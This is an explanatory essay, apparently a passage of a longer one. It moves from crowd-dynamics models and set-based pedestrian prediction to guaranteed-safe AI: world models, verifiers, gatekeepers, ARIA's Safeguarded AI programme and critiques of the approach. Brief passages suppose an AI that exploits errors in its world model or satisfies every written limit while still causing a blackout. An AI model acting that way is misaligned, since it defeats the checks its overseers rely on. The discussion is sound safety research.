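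Suppose a fund doesn't borrow or sell short, and puts at most 5% of its money into any one company. If one of these companies fails overnight, the fund loses at most 5% of what it originally invested, even if the price falls to zero without a trade on the way. If the share price had doubled first, the loss could be almost 10% of the fund's current value. To keep the possible loss below 5% of current value as well, the fund has to sell some of its holding as the price rises, which requires an open market and a buyer.

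If all the companies fail together, the fund can lose everything. In a financial market, we can therefore prove limits only on what a position can lose or on what an exchange's rules allow, and the price remains unpredictable.

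## Crowds

People in a crowd can change their minds as freely as traders in a market, but their positions can't jump the way prices can. A person has a top speed, takes up space and doesn't vanish. These facts make it possible to prove things about a crowd without predicting anyone's decisions.

A crowd simulation gives each person a rule of behaviour and computes where everyone goes, while a set-based prediction for the same crowd encloses every place each person could reach, whatever they choose to do.

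### Simulating people with social forces

The best-known simulation model dates from 1995. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treat a pedestrian's intentions as if they were forces. For person $i$, the model is

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \frac{v_i^0 e_i - v_i}{\tau} + \sum_{j \ne i} f_{ij} + \sum_B f_{iB} + \text{random fluctuations}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the velocity the person would like to have. The actual velocity $v_i$ equals $w_i$, except that its magnitude can't exceed 1.3 times the desired speed $v_i^0$, which averages 1.34 m/s. The first term steers the person back towards the desired speed and direction $e_i$ within about $\tau = 0.5$ seconds. The terms $f_{ij}$ and $f_{iB}$ keep the person away from other people and from walls.

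The repulsion between people is

$$f_{ij} = -\nabla\left(V_0\, e^{-b/\sigma}\right), \qquad V_0 = 2.1\ \text{m}^2/\text{s}^2, \quad \sigma = 0.3\ \text{m}.$$

The distance $b$ measures how close person $i$ is to the stretch that person $j$ will cover in the next two seconds. (It is the shorter half-axis of an ellipse that passes through $i$ and has the ends of this stretch as its foci.)

These few terms are enough to make simulated pedestrians form lanes in a busy corridor, and to make two groups take turns passing through a narrow door, much as real people do. But a safety proof may need the positions of individuals, not just these patterns.

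Positions are hard to enclose even when only two people meet. Suppose $j$ walks at 1.34 m/s straight towards $i$, who is 1.34 m away and a distance $y$ to one side of $j$'s path. Then $b = |y|$, and the model pushes $i$ further to that side at $7e^{-|y|/0.3}$ m/s². This push is almost 7 m/s² one millimetre from the path and reverses direction across it, so the force jumps at $y = 0$ and no finite logarithmic norm exists there. If $y$ is not known to the millimetre, a solver has to follow both a push to the left and a push to the right, and 20 such meetings give about a million combinations. Helbing and Molnár give the choice between passing on the left and on the right as one reason for including random fluctuations.

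*Quantitative Description of Pedestrian Dynamics with a Force based Model* (2009) points out that the equations for all pedestrians form one high-dimensional system. Each person has two coordinates and two velocity components, so a crowd of 6,000 has 24,000 variables.

### Instability in dense crowds

When people stand so close that their bodies touch, they can no longer choose how to move. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen analysed video of a fatal crush on 12 January 2006 in Mina, near Mecca, where pilgrims were walking towards a 44 m wide bridge entrance. They tracked people in an area of 20 m by 14 m and found two sudden changes in how the crowd moved.

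At 11:53 a.m. the smooth flow turned into stop-and-go waves, just as the outflow from the area fell below 0.8 people per metre of width per second. At 12:19 p.m. the waves gave way to what Helbing and colleagues call crowd turbulence, in which the crowd shoved people in random directions. Some fell, and those behind them couldn't stop. The ground was flat and open, and hardly anyone was walking the other way.

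Local density rose above 10 people per square metre, but density alone was a poor warning sign. Helbing and colleagues therefore propose multiplying it by the variance of the velocities, and they call the product pressure. Turbulence began when pressure passed 0.02 per second squared, and the accident began when pressure peaked.

According to *Saving Human Lives* (2014), many crowd disasters result from such contact forces rather than from a stampede or mass panic. The original social-force model doesn't produce this turbulence, but *Modeling Crowd Turbulence by Many-Particle Simulations* (2007) reproduces it by making people push harder for space in crowded areas. Tiny changes in the distance between two people then change the forces greatly and cause sudden, involuntary movements.

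Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) found more order in a more recent study, *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*. They filmed the opening ceremony of the San Fermín festival from nearby balconies in four years. The ceremony packs over 5,000 people into a square in Pamplona about 50 m long and 20 m wide. Software detected people's heads to measure density, and compared successive images to measure how each part of the crowd moved.

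The average density rose steadily to almost 6 people per square metre, with up to 9 in places. When the average passed $4.0 \pm 0.5$, groups of hundreds of people abruptly began to move together in circular orbits, with a period of about 18 seconds and no outside signal. They turned clockwise and anticlockwise equally often. The period was proportional to the width of the space, so the crowd oscillated faster after security staff split it in two.

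Gu and colleagues conclude that such crowds are "not chaotic but periodic". They found the same oscillations in video from the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, where 21 people died. Earlier work had described that crowd as turbulent. Their finding may not explain what happened in Mina, where the crowd was walking in one direction.

The evidence that the crowd's motion is periodic is a peak in its frequency spectrum. The peak shows that the motion has a rhythm, but not whether nearby states separate, and a chaotic system can have one too. The crowd's speed, unlike its direction, fluctuated irregularly. Even if the rhythm were perfectly regular, the published frequency of $0.35 \pm 0.05$ radians per second would be too uncertain for long forecasts. The predicted direction of motion could be wrong by 90 degrees after 31 seconds and by 180 degrees after 63 seconds.

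The cause of the oscillations is also uncertain. In the model by Gu and colleagues, the walls push the crowd back while people's feet drive it in a direction that keeps turning away from the direction of motion. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) gets similar circles, each lasting about 12 seconds, by modeling how people's legs follow their upper bodies when they lose balance. A proof based on one of these models wouldn't apply to the other. More data might show which model is better, but field studies are rare because data from dense crowds are hard to collect, according to *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025).

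The oscillations could still serve as an alarm. Gu and Guiselin write in *The movements of a crowd are not chaotic but predictable* that a simple analysis of surveillance video can detect them in real time. The oscillations don't always lead to harm. Physics Today (2025) reports that the festival's opening ceremony has never caused a known serious injury.

### The occupancy disc

A set-based prediction leaves out forces and intentions. It assumes only that a person's acceleration never exceeds $a$ and their speed never exceeds $v_{\max}$. If the person starts at $x_0$ with velocity $v_0$ and accelerates by $u(s)$ at time $s$, then

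$$x(t) = x_0 + v_0 t + \int_0^t (t - s)\,u(s)\,ds.$$

Since $|u(s)| \le a$, the integral has length at most $\tfrac12 a t^2$. The person's centre is therefore in a disc of that radius around $x_0 + v_0 t$, the point they would reach by walking at constant velocity. Adding the body's radius $r$ to the disc's radius gives the area the person might occupy.

The speed limit provides another disc. The person can't reach top speed before $t_v = (v_{\max} - |v_0|)/a$, and from then on they move at most $v_{\max}$ per second. So for $t > t_v$ they are also within

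$$\tfrac12 a t_v^2 + v_{\max}(t - t_v) + r$$

of the point $x_0 + v_0 t_v$.

Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, use this method to protect pedestrians from automated cars. Their values are $a = 0.6$ m/s², $v_{\max} = 2$ m/s and $r = 0.35$ m. For someone walking at 1.34 m/s, $t_v$ is 1.1 seconds, and the radii are:

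| Time | Disc from the acceleration limit | Disc from the speed limit | Smaller radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.65 m | not needed yet | 0.65 m |
| 3 s | 3.05 m | 4.51 m | 3.05 m |
| 10 s | 30.35 m | 18.51 m | 18.51 m |

The person must be in both discs, so the true set is slightly smaller still.

The radius grows quadratically at first and then linearly. It can't grow exponentially, because the calculation for one person doesn't involve anyone else. If someone steps aside for another person, that step is one of the allowed accelerations. An error of 0.2 m in the starting position adds 0.2 m to the radius at any later time, and an error of 0.1 m/s in the starting velocity adds at most 0.1 m per second. The computing time is proportional to the number of people.

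The bound depends on the two limits. Someone who breaks into a run at 3 m/s² is 1.5 m from their expected position after one second, but the disc allows for only 0.3 m. In a crush, other people may also push someone past the acceleration limit. Koschi and colleagues tested the discs on recordings of 11 people filmed from a moving car and 389 people in a Zurich street, and the discs always contained the real person. But the first test used only people who were walking, and its allowances for measurement error, up to 1.5 m/s in speed, made the discs much bigger. If the car measures a speed or acceleration above the limit, the program raises the limit, but only from then on.

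### When the discs fill the square

With such weak assumptions, the discs soon leave no room to move. If 100 people are scattered at random in a square of 1,000 m², about the size of the one in Pamplona, then about 66% of positions for a delivery robot with a radius of 0.5 m are certain to be free one second from now, and about 2% three seconds from now. After ten seconds, a single person's disc has an area of 1,077 m², which is larger than the square.

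With 6,000 people, the discs cover everything within the first second. Each disc does not account for the space other people take up, so the discs overlap enough to allow all 6,000 people to stand in the same spot.

A robot that can stop almost at once can still move among people by using online verification with stopping as its fallback. As with the car, this guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if someone walks into it. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) lists this among existing safety concepts as passive safety.

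Cars need more time to stop, so wide discs are a bigger problem for them. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes a pedestrian on a zebra crossing whose predicted set keeps two automated cars from driving on. It proposes smaller sets, based on how people in the same mode of behaviour have moved in the past. Such a set may not contain a pedestrian who moves in a way those people didn't.

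### Trimming the discs with traffic rules

Koschi and colleagues instead remove the parts of each disc that a pedestrian may not legally enter. In their program, pedestrians normally stay on pavements and on crossings where they have priority. The program relaxes these rules separately:

- If there is no usable pavement, or the person is already on the road, they may walk up to 1 m from its edge.
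- If they can't stop before the road, they may enter it but brake at 0.6 m/s².
- If they have gone too far to stop like this, they cross by the shortest way, within a corridor 2 m wide.

The program drops a rule for a particular person once it detects that they have broken it or can no longer keep it. That person's set grows and, according to the page for CommonRoad's published tool *SPOT*, the area in which the car can drive shrinks.

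But the car has been relying on the rule until then. In one test case, a pedestrian stepped onto the road at 1.40 m/s. A pedestrian slowing at 0.6 m/s² from that speed stops in 1.6 m, and the program predicted they would stay near the edge. Half a second later they had taken another step, and the program predicted they would cross. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m in that half second, and its earlier proof didn't allow for someone in the middle of the road.

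There may then be no safe manoeuvre left. In a simulated case, a pedestrian enters a crossing on a red light in front of a car travelling at 13.8 m/s. The car can avoid a collision only by swerving into the next lane, which another car may be using. At 12.5 m/s, emergency braking would also have prevented the collision.

Koschi and Althoff therefore promise only what they call legal safety: the automated car doesn't cause an accident as long as others behave acceptably. They argue that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) also assumes that pedestrians obey the road code, and calls this "somewhat strict". Unlike an exchange, where software applies the rules to every order, a road has nothing that forces pedestrians to wait for a green light.

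Some pedestrians are out of sight, for example behind a parked van. Koschi and Althoff place imaginary pedestrians along the edge of the car's field of view and let them move in any direction, at any speed up to a set maximum. The safety proof then also covers real pedestrians who are hidden, but the car must slow down even when nobody is there.

### Counting people

For a whole crowd, conservation gives a much simpler bound. People enter and leave a square only through its entrances and exits, so the number inside is

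$$N(t) = N(0) + \text{entries} - \text{exits}.$$

Suppose a square of 1,000 m² holds 1,000 people, and the organisers want at most 3 per square metre, or 3,000 in total. The entrances admit at most 5 people per second, and the exits can let out up to 4 per second.

If 4 people leave per second, the number of people grows by at most one per second and takes at least 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) to reach 3,000. But an exit's capacity only limits how many people can leave, and they may all prefer to stay. A sound bound has to allow for this case, in which the number could grow by 5 per second and reach the limit after 400 seconds, less than seven minutes.

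If a gate closes whenever 3,000 people are inside, the set of states with $N \le 3{,}000$ is invariant. The proof then has no fixed time limit and holds for as long as the gate works, however chaotically people move inside.

The gate needs an accurate count, and counting errors add up. Suppose the entry counters miss up to 1% of people and the exit counters count up to 1% too many. After 20,000 recorded entries and 17,000 recorded exits, the display shows 3,000, but as many as 3,370 people may be inside.

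If everyone has to leave, exits that let out 4 people per second need 12.5 minutes to clear 3,000 people. In Mina, however, the local flow fell to a third or less where the density exceeded 6 people per square metre. If the same happened at these exits, clearing the crowd would take at least 37.5 minutes. If the entrances stayed open, about 220 more people would join the crowd every minute, which would make it denser and could slow the exits further. A proof that uses an exit's normal capacity must therefore also show that the crowd in front of it stays sparse enough to maintain that flow. *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (Johansson, Helbing and colleagues, 2008) advises operating pedestrian facilities well below their maximum capacity for this reason.

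### A local crush below the average limit

If 3,000 people spread out evenly over a 1,000 m² square, the density is 3 per square metre, which is comfortable enough. But they could also stand in 300 m² at 10 per square metre and leave 700 m² empty. The count at the gate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

In Mina, the highest local densities were about twice the average. At that ratio, an average of 3 would mean local peaks of 6, the density at which the flow there collapsed. An average of 3 is also below the density at which the crowd in Pamplona began to oscillate. Both comparisons rely on observations of particular crowds, and people who all rush towards a stage or away from a fire may pack together more densely than those crowds did.

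Barriers can make the bound more local. If they divide the square into 20 pens of 50 m², each with its own gate and a limit of 150 people, no more than 150 can press together in any one pen. Those 150 could still crowd into 15 m² of the pen. Smaller pens tighten the bound, but barriers also get in the way when people need to leave.

### What mean-field limits prove

Since following thousands of individuals is hard, mathematicians often replace them with a smooth density $f(t, x, v)$, which describes how many people are near position $x$ with velocity $v$ at time $t$. A mean-field limit is a theorem that the simulated crowd approaches this density as the number of people $N$ goes to infinity.

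*Recent developments in controlled crowd dynamics* (2019) explains the usual proof. It measures the difference between two crowds by the Wasserstein distance $W$, the average distance that people would have to move to turn one crowd into the other, with differences in velocity included. If the forces between people change smoothly enough with position, Dobrushin's inequality states that

$$W(t) \le e^{Lt}\, W(0),$$

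where $L$ depends on how sharply the forces change. This is the same exponential factor that limits enclosures of single trajectories.

*Mean Field Limit and Propagation of Chaos for a Pedestrian Flow Model* (2016) bounds the error by negative powers of $N$. (Propagation of chaos means that individuals who start out statistically independent remain nearly so in a large crowd. It has nothing to do with Lyapunov exponents.)

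Whether a real crowd is large enough depends on the constants. If people start at random positions and velocities in a plane, $W(0)$ typically shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$. If we take $W(0) = N^{-1/4}$ and $L = 1$ per second as round numbers, the initial error for 6,000 people is 0.11, and after three seconds the bound is 2.3. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 after ten seconds, the crowd would need about $2 \times 10^{21}$ people. The actual error may be far smaller, but the inequality doesn't prove that it is.

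The theory fits dense crowds especially badly. The standard proofs assume that every person influences every other with a weight of $1/N$, but in a crush each person feels mainly the few people touching them, and those forces change very sharply. Part of the crowd can also be dangerously dense even when the average error is small. With 6,000 people, an average error of 0.1 m would allow 60 of them to be 10 m from where the density puts them, and 60 extra people in a few square metres are enough for a crush.

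## The world model of a guaranteed-safe AI

An AI system that runs a power grid has to deal with the weather, an energy market and the habits of millions of people. Some researchers want such a system to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, since aircraft and nuclear power plants already have to meet comparable standards. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family of approaches that aim to provide such guarantees.

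### World model, specification and verifier

The guaranteed-safe AI approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the extent to which it does. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier only has to check the AI's outputs.

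In the formal version of the definition, the world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)).$$

The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the AI's next observation. It returns a set because nobody can give an exact probability for everything. Suppose tomorrow's peak demand for electricity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 GW, and we know only that its mean lies between 22 and 24 GW. The chance of a peak above 27 GW is then at most 0.14%, the value for a mean of 24 GW. If the specification's limit is 0.2%, the system meets it wherever in that range the true mean lies.

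Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model include a set of things people might do and that the verifier check the specification for each of them, much as the discs around pedestrians cover every step they might take.

The definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to overapproximate them conservatively. Like an enclosure, an overapproximation includes everything that can happen and possibly some things that can't. How much of the world the model must cover depends on the specification. Very little is relevant to a limit on a boiler's temperature, but almost everything is relevant to the paper's example of forbidding any action that may plausibly cause harm to a human.

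Several kinds of guarantee qualify. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation also qualifies, as does an estimate that approaches the correct value as computing time grows without limit. Such an estimate can be badly wrong at any particular moment, because random sampling can miss a rare disaster for a very long time. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and put these estimates at levels 6 and 7. For strong guarantees they ask for level 8 or higher, where the verifier can also bound how much it has left unchecked after a finite time. Sound bounds are at level 9.

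### What the framework paper says about chaos and long horizons

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss chaos in one paragraph and a footnote. They give three replies to the argument that chaotic dynamics might make a sufficiently accurate world model impossible even in principle.

One is that the world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a guarantee for $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With steps of one hour, this gives:

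| $\varepsilon$ per hour | One week | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 98.3% | 0.016% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 99.98% | 91.6% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 99.9998% | 99.9% |

(Strictly, $\varepsilon$ must limit the chance of an error given that the model has been right so far. Otherwise only the slightly weaker bound $1 - n\varepsilon$ holds.)

The formula covers models that may be wrong, but chaos causes a problem even when the model is sound. A sound weather model allows so many different storms three weeks from now that the verifier can't prove anything about a particular one, and reducing $\varepsilon$ doesn't change that.

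They also argue that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that sufficiently accurate world models must then be possible. This is partly right, but an agent can carry out a plan by correcting its course along the way, as the car under feedback control did, without being able to predict much in advance. Its success shows that the outcomes it steers towards are controllable, but the side effects it doesn't steer may still be unpredictable.

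Finally, they point out that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. If no model is good enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing else can ensure it either. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims certainty by other means, but it doesn't show that the approach can deliver a guarantee where others can't.

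The paper deals with long horizons mainly by proposing to avoid them. An operator can deploy an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again, so the verifier has less to check each time. This works only if the effects of an approved action are over, or reversible, by the next approval. One of the paper's examples is an AI that designs geoengineering schemes to stabilise the climate verifiably. Approving such a scheme one hour at a time would help little if its effects lasted for decades.

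### The objection from chaos, step by step

The objection is stronger when its steps are separate:

1. Whatever an AI does disturbs its surroundings, and some of these are chaotic.
2. Sound bounds on the path that the surroundings take soon cover everything possible.
3. No verifier can then settle a specification about that path.
4. The approach therefore can't give a useful guarantee.

An AI could decide which power stations run at what time. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a British research programme, lists balancing electricity grids among its possible demonstrations.

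**Disturbing the surroundings.** This step is hard to dispute. A nuclear power station releases more energy as waste heat than as electricity, so running it instead of a station elsewhere changes the air near both. According to the usual account of weather forecasting, even a tiny difference in the air leads to different storms within a few weeks.

Whether this matters depends on how the specification defines harm. Suppose it requires that nobody dies who would have lived if the AI had done nothing. Different weather causes different road accidents, so almost any schedule, however careful, would violate this within a few months. A specification about probabilities avoids the problem. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's revised plan, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. If a deadly storm next month has a probability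 of 2% under either schedule, the AI has not made it more likely. But proving this requires a probabilistic model of the weather, because an enclosure contains no probabilities.

**Bounds that cover everything possible.** Sound bounds on the weather cover every possible state beyond the forecast limit, and in practice much sooner, since nobody can compute a useful enclosure for a weather model. But the full range of possibilities may be quite narrow. For example, wind farms with a capacity of 10 GW produce between 0 and 10 GW whatever the weather.

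Other parts of the grid are under feedback control, so bounds on them need not widen. When a station fails, the grid's frequency drops. If the rotating machines in a 50 Hz grid store 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy, losing 1.5 GW makes the frequency fall by 0.25 Hz per second at first. Automatic controllers have to react within a second or two, long before the AI draws up its next schedule. A proof about the schedule can assume that these controllers work if a separate proof covers them.

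**Specifications that no verifier can settle.** A wide bound prevents a proof only if some of the states inside it violate the specification. A bound too wide to prove a specification about a particular storm may still be narrow enough to prove that the power stays on.

### An hour, a week and ten years

Suppose the grid has 10 GW of wind farms and 30 GW of stations that can run on demand, the largest of which produces 1.5 GW. Demand never exceeds 28 GW. Within an hour, demand can rise by at most 2 GW and wind output can fall by at most 3 GW. A station that is switched off takes up to an hour to start, and at most one station is out of order at any time.

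In the worst case for the next hour, demand rises by 2 GW, wind output falls by 3 GW and the largest station fails. If the running stations have 6.5 GW to spare and can deliver it quickly enough, supply will cover demand. The only weather forecast the proof needs is a limit on how fast the wind can drop.

At the start of each hour for the next week, the AI can turn on enough additional stations to restore the spare capacity by the end of the hour, running all of them if necessary. If all of them are running and the largest fails, 28.5 GW remain, which is enough for peak demand without any wind. This rule therefore works every hour, and the states it permits form an invariant set. Only fuel runs out, and a stock sufficient for 5,000 GWh lasts at least 178 hours at peak demand, ten hours longer than a week.

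The AI may still use ordinary weather forecasts to choose a cheap schedule. If a forecast is wrong, the electricity costs more, but the proof holds because it doesn't rely on the forecast.

Over ten years, the proof depends on regular fuel deliveries and on all the assumed limits staying true. If peak demand grows by 1% a year, it exceeds 28.5 GW in less than two years. Stations also age, and customers buy electric cars. The proof can't be extended to ten years because nobody can guarantee today how much electricity people will want in 2036. Chaos is not the obstacle, since the proof never relied on predicting the weather.

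| Specification | Next hour | Next week | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No station exceeds its rated output. | Provable | Provable | Provable while its limiters work |
| Supply covers demand. | Provable with 6.5 GW to spare | Provable with enough fuel | Only while the assumed limits hold |
| The wind farms produce at least 4 GW throughout. | Provable if they produce 7 GW now | Not provable | Not provable |
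| Shortages average less than one hour a year. | Not applicable | Not applicable | Provable if a probabilistic model supports it |

The specification in the last row allows occasional failures, which helps over long periods. Suppose a model limits the probability of a shortage to $10^{-4}$ in every hour. The expected total shortage time over ten years is then at most 8.8 hours, or 0.88 hours a year. But the same limit guarantees almost nothing about avoiding shortages entirely, because the probability of at least one in those ten years could still exceed 99.9%.

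A useful guarantee may therefore still be possible. An AI can have a proof that its schedule will maintain the electricity supply without having one about the storms the schedule might cause. But someone has to decide to leave those storms out of the specification, and they can't justify that decision with mathematics.

### Dickson's critique and the replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson criticised the approach on practical engineering grounds. He pointed out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no physical machine in use today comes with a proof of its real-world behaviour. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for internal faults. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about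 rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

Nora Ammann and Steve Omohundro, two of the framework paper's co-authors, have replied to such criticism. The exchange covers three difficulties: knowing the laws that govern a system, knowing its present state, and computing what follows.

**Physical law.** Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of formal rules. Omohundro replies that the known theories of particles and gravity cover all ordinary phenomena on Earth, an argument he takes from the physicist Sean Carroll. Others in the discussion object that engineers can't derive how water freezes from these theories alone and depend on measurements.

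For chaos, this disagreement matters less than it may seem. The Lorenz system is defined by three short equations with no uncertainty, yet its horizon is still finite. In the power grid, the uncertainty lies in demand. Engineers know the laws of electric circuits very well, but they can't derive from physics how many people will switch on a kettle at half-time of a televised match.

Dickson doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the present state to start an accurate simulation. A recent scan of about one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a scan of a whole brain would produce about a billion terabytes.

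Ammann replies that only exact predictions require complete data. A model can correctly bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Enclosures use the same idea, which removes the need for an exact starting state. But a correct bound isn't necessarily useful, and in a chaotic system better data keep it useful only slightly longer.

Dickson argues that to predict a virus's effects precisely, a computer would have to simulate a whole human body for years, whereas a leading project in 2022 simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann answers that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect anyone, and checking this requires only a model of each pair of proteins in a tiny patch of cell membrane. She acknowledges that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

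Omohundro adds that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. A weight on a spring with $m x'' = -kx$ keeps its total energy

$$E = \tfrac12 m (x')^2 + \tfrac12 k x^2,$$

so it never moves further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from the centre, however long it swings. The trapping ellipsoid of the Lorenz system shows that such a bound can exist even when the motion is chaotic. Nobody has a general method for finding useful ones in systems as complex as an economy.

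Faster computers and better theorem provers help with problems that are large but not chaotic. A grid with 1,000 power lines, for example, has 499,500 pairs of lines that could fail and more than 166 million sets of three. However, no amount of computing can make a true reachable set smaller. Dickson expected AI to help decisively only once it was superintelligent, while Ammann and Omohundro expected substantial help much sooner. Progress since then in writing and checking formal proofs supports Ammann and Omohundro's view.

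Omohundro's other answer is to design systems that need less prediction. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would produce only sequences that a safety board has approved and signed, so it wouldn't have to work out whether a sequence is dangerous. Similarly, the scheduling rule for the grid keeps enough capacity ready without predicting the wind.

Rules that protect against accidents may not protect against an opponent. Replying to Omohundro, one critic said he could follow all the rules of bridge design and still deliberately build a bridge that collapses. A capable AI might find a schedule that satisfies every written limit and still causes a blackout through a mechanism the world model leaves out.

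Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields that science understands well and that chaos doesn't dominate, which for her include electrical grids but not chatbots. She also thinks that guarantees over short horizons can be enough. In the design she describes, an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The proof has to show only that the cautious controller could still recover the system after the next step or two. If it couldn't, the cautious controller takes over before those steps are taken. As with the car, this requires a state from which recovery is possible, and a national grid has no simple equivalent of pulling over.

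### Learned world models

People may not be able to write a sufficiently accurate model by hand for systems as complicated as an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning to supply such models, preferably in a form that experts can inspect. A proof about a learned model $\hat f$ needs a further argument to apply to the real system.

The argument is to treat the mismatch as a disturbance. If the true rate of change never differs from $\hat f(x)$ by more than $\varepsilon$, then the real system obeys

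$$x' = \hat f(x) + w, \qquad |w| \le \varepsilon,$$

and an enclosure that allows for every such $w$ also contains the real trajectory. The mismatch changes as the state changes, so the verifier must let $w$ vary over time. A tool that treats disturbances as unknown constants, as JuliaReach does, would not give a valid proof here.

Many learned models predict one step at a time and use each prediction as the starting point for the next, which is called a rollout. Suppose a single step from any real state is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and the model enlarges the distance between two states by a factor of at most $L$ per step. After $n$ steps, the error is at most

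$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and steps of one hour:

| $L$ | Error after a day | Error after a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.68 |
| 1.1 | 0.88 | about 900,000 |

A small increase in $L$ can turn a good bound into a useless one. Actual errors usually grow more slowly than the bound, but they also depend on the number of steps. For example, Pangu-Weather's forecasts stopped being useful much sooner with one-hour steps than with 24-hour steps.

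The formula also requires the error bound $\varepsilon$ to hold in every state the real system can reach, including states absent from the training data. Testing can't establish this. If a model makes no error above $\varepsilon$ in 10,000 randomly chosen hours, we can be 95% confident that it exceeds $\varepsilon$ in at most 0.03% of all hours, which still allows about 26 such hours over ten years. The inference also assumes that future hours resemble the tested ones, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

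An AI that searches for good plans makes this worse. Suppose one schedule in a million is unsafe but classified as safe by the model, and these schedules look unusually cheap because they leave out some reserve. A person who picks a schedule at random will probably never encounter one. An AI that compares a billion schedules by price will find about a thousand of them and may well choose one.

One partial remedy is to keep many models instead of one. Bayesian methods give each model a probability according to how well it fits the data, and the verifier checks the plan against all of them. If the plan leads to a blackout in models with a combined probability of 1%, the estimated risk is at least 1%, even if the best model predicts no blackout. Using many models doesn't help if they all share a mistake.

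Another option is to monitor the model in use and switch to a backup when observations contradict it. In the grid example, the model assumes that wind output falls by at most 3 GW per hour, or 0.25 GW in five minutes. If a monitor checks every five minutes and finds that output has fallen by 1 GW, the assumption was false, and the drop has used 0.75 GW more of the reserve than the proof allowed for. An extra reserve can cover this first shortfall, but only if something limits the shortfall's size. Monitoring also can't prevent harm that occurs before any observation contradicts the model.

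### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest test of these ideas discussed here is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple first published its original plan in February 2024. The plan centred on a gatekeeper, an AI-based system that would let another AI act only within agreed and verified limits. One part of the programme would build a language for world models and a proof checker, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results to a system such as a power grid.

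Dalrymple wanted guarantees that cover an infinite family of plausible initial conditions, as reachability analysis does. An updated version of the plan still accepted sound bounds, but it also allowed estimates that are correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided that their developers use adversarial training.

Dalrymple also hoped that governments would agree to use advanced AI only with gatekeepers if a demonstration convinced them that gatekeepers could make it safe within 15 years, while delivering more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

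The revised plan of May 2026 drops that strategy. Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons. AI has advanced faster than expected, so the programme cancelled its machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for it to modelling and verification tools. A timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The plan does not list chaos or the difficulty of modelling over long horizons as a reason.

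The change nevertheless moves the programme away from systems where chaos is a problem. Its first applications are now in cybersecurity, where a program's instructions define most of its behaviour exactly and an invariant can hold for as long as the program runs. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in a project that included a helicopter. The programme plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

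Weather and climate models remain on the list, but Ammann suggests that verification may have to establish their consistency instead of their correctness, because the causes are uncertain and the evidence comes in many forms. For example, a consistency check might prove that all the water leaving a model's ocean arrives in its atmosphere, but the model could still predict rain in the wrong place.
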